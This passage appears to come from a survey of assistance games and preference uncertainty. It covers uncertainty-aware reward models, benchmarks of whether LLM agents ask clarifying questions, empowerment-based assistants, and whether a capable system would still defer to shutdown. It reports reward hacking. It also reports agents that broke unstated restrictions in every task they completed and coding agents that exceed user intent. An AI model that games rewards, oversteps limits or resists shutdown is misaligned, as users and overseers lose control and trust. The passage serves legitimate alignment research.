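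Much of the recent work reduces the computation needed to represent uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that share most of one network, and others that average several models into one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes full ensembles as too computationally demanding for training large language models. It instead uses one model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a statistical guarantee on how often the range is right. Such guarantees normally require new answers to resemble those used for calibration, so this one may not hold as training changes the chatbot's answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a full probability distribution over each answer's reward, from which designers can calculate a suitably cautious score.

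*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also uses disagreement among the people who supply the feedback. Ordinary training absorbs this disagreement into the reward model and ignores it when training the system that acts. Accounting for it and for disagreement within an ensemble reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated control tasks, so the figure may not carry over to language models.

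These methods make training more cautious, but they use only part of Russell's proposal. The chatbot learns to maximise an average or cautious score, and normally does not consult the ensemble after training. If the score is the ensemble's average, this is the case described earlier, where the machine can learn nothing more and optimises the average of its candidate reward functions. A penalty for uncertainty teaches the chatbot to avoid answers whose reward is uncertain, but does not give it a reason to ask the user what she wants.

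### Whether agents ask when the goal is unclear

A machine that represents uncertainty about its objective would sometimes ask for clarification. Several tests in 2026 measured whether language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, ask when their instructions are incomplete.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from well-specified tasks to make 285 incomplete ones. Agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 per cent of the incomplete versions when it could not ask questions and 78 per cent when it could. The share of trials in which agents asked questions ranged from 97 per cent for GPT-5.2 on those tasks to zero for Gemini 3 Flash on a set of coding tasks.

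Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The model asked 266 questions in 300 trials when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. The analysis of the off-switch game in which questions burden the human predicts this drop. However, the researchers also told the model to interrupt the executive only to prevent a factual failure, so an agent that was only following instructions would also have asked fewer questions.

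*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of 300 tasks, each with three to five hidden gaps. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. A simulated colleague answered any question about a gap and called all other questions irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

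| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

An agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61 per cent chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only about 14 per cent of the time. The low pass rates therefore understate how often agents notice that something is missing, though every model resolved less than 40 per cent of the gaps in the software tasks.

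Agents also tend to ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at fixed points during a task. When the goal was missing, agents solved 40 per cent of tasks if they never learned it, 78 per cent if they learned it 10 per cent of the way through, and 39 per cent if they learned it 70 per cent of the way through, by which point it no longer helped. In 300 separate sessions where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through.

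The most recent of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used five newer models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time with full information and 12.5 per cent with the goal missing. Averaged over all the incomplete tasks, the same models asked for information in 26.6 per cent of runs under one harness but in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent under the other three. Nobody answered the questions, but Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success on the tasks with missing goals to 36.6 per cent.

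Missing rules caused a different problem. When Huang and colleagues did not tell agents about restrictions on what they were allowed to do, the agents completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks but broke a restriction in every task they completed. They could hardly have known the restrictions, but they rarely asked whether there were any. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise reports that coding agents given vague instructions consistently go beyond what the user intended. An agent that does not consider that a restriction might exist has no reason to ask about it, like a robot whose prior omits something people care about.

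Results from real use are somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic cautions that Claude might be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments, and that features of the product may affect the figures.

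### What the trained network has learned

Asking questions does not prove that an agent represents uncertainty about what people want. Shah argued that deep learning selects networks for how they behave, and that only some of the selected networks would reason like an assistant. The safety arguments depend on the network itself keeping track of what people might want, so including uncertainty in the training game is not enough.

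Suppose designers train a booking assistant in an assistance game. Training could produce a network that estimates what Alice might want and asks her whenever her answer could change the booking. It could also produce one that asks whenever a hotel is expensive. If the expensive hotels in training were exactly the ones Alice might refuse, both networks would get the same score. But if the assistant later considered a cheap hotel beside a motorway, which Alice might also refuse, only the first network would ask. The off-switch theorem gives no assurance that the second network will defer, even though its designers trained it in a game where deferring was the best policy.

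AssistanceZero partly answers this concern, because people can read its probabilities for each block and compare them with the blueprint. It also uses evidence from earlier in the game. Without the part of the network that remembers past events, the assistant's contribution to the house fell from 25 per cent to about zero. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search that explicitly averages over possible houses and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. The network had learned to act helpfully without that calculation, and nobody has shown how it represents the uncertainty behind its choices.

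Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter language model for asking relevant questions and resolving the gaps in its tasks, which involved either databases or software. The model improved at both skills and solved more tasks, and some of the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other. The researchers conclude that it had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. The transfer suggests that the model had not just learned a rule specific to databases or to software. But people had planted the gaps in both types of task using the same criteria, so the model could have learned to recognise such gaps without representing what a user might want.

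### Helping without inferring rewards

Another way to avoid a wrong prior over preferences is to help people without estimating what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions affect what happens next. The algorithm learns to predict future situations both from the assistant's action alone and from the assistant's and the person's actions together. It rewards the assistant when knowing the person's action makes the outcome much easier to predict. For example, a person facing a locked door ends up on the same side whatever she tries, but if the assistant unlocks it, where she ends up depends on what she does.

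*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, using 554 programming problems. With one small language model, training for empowerment led to correct solutions for 28.2 per cent of the problems, against 15.6 per cent for the best alternative. With another model, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a difference about the size of the margin of error. With both models, users accepted suggestions more often from an alternative that kept them short than from the version trained for empowerment.

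Empowerment doesn't need a prior over preferences, but designers still fix the objective in advance, and it can conflict with what someone wants. A person who asks for a finished house may not want an assistant that leaves every decision open so that her choices matter more. As with the obedience rules discussed earlier, designers specify much less than a full set of human preferences, but they can still specify the wrong thing.

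### Deference by a more capable system

None of these experiments tests whether a system far more capable than its overseers would defer to them. Participants in the Minecraft study still preferred an expert human to AssistanceZero. In the tests of language-model agents, the simulated user knew exactly what was missing, and an answer could only help the agent complete its task, so the agents had an obvious reason to ask and no reason to avoid correction. Nobody ordered them to stop when they calculated that continuing would be better for the user. Laidlaw and colleagues mention Russell's argument that assistance games could help people control superintelligent AI, but their experiment did not test it.

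The tests so far mostly measure how agents behave while they still need information from people, whereas the argument from fully updated deference concerns what they do afterwards. Researchers could test that argument more directly in a simulated world where they know what the agent's human overseer wants. They could give the agent an off switch, a wrong model of the overseer and more information than the overseer has, let it learn until further questions were no longer worth asking, and see whether it still obeyed an order to shut down.
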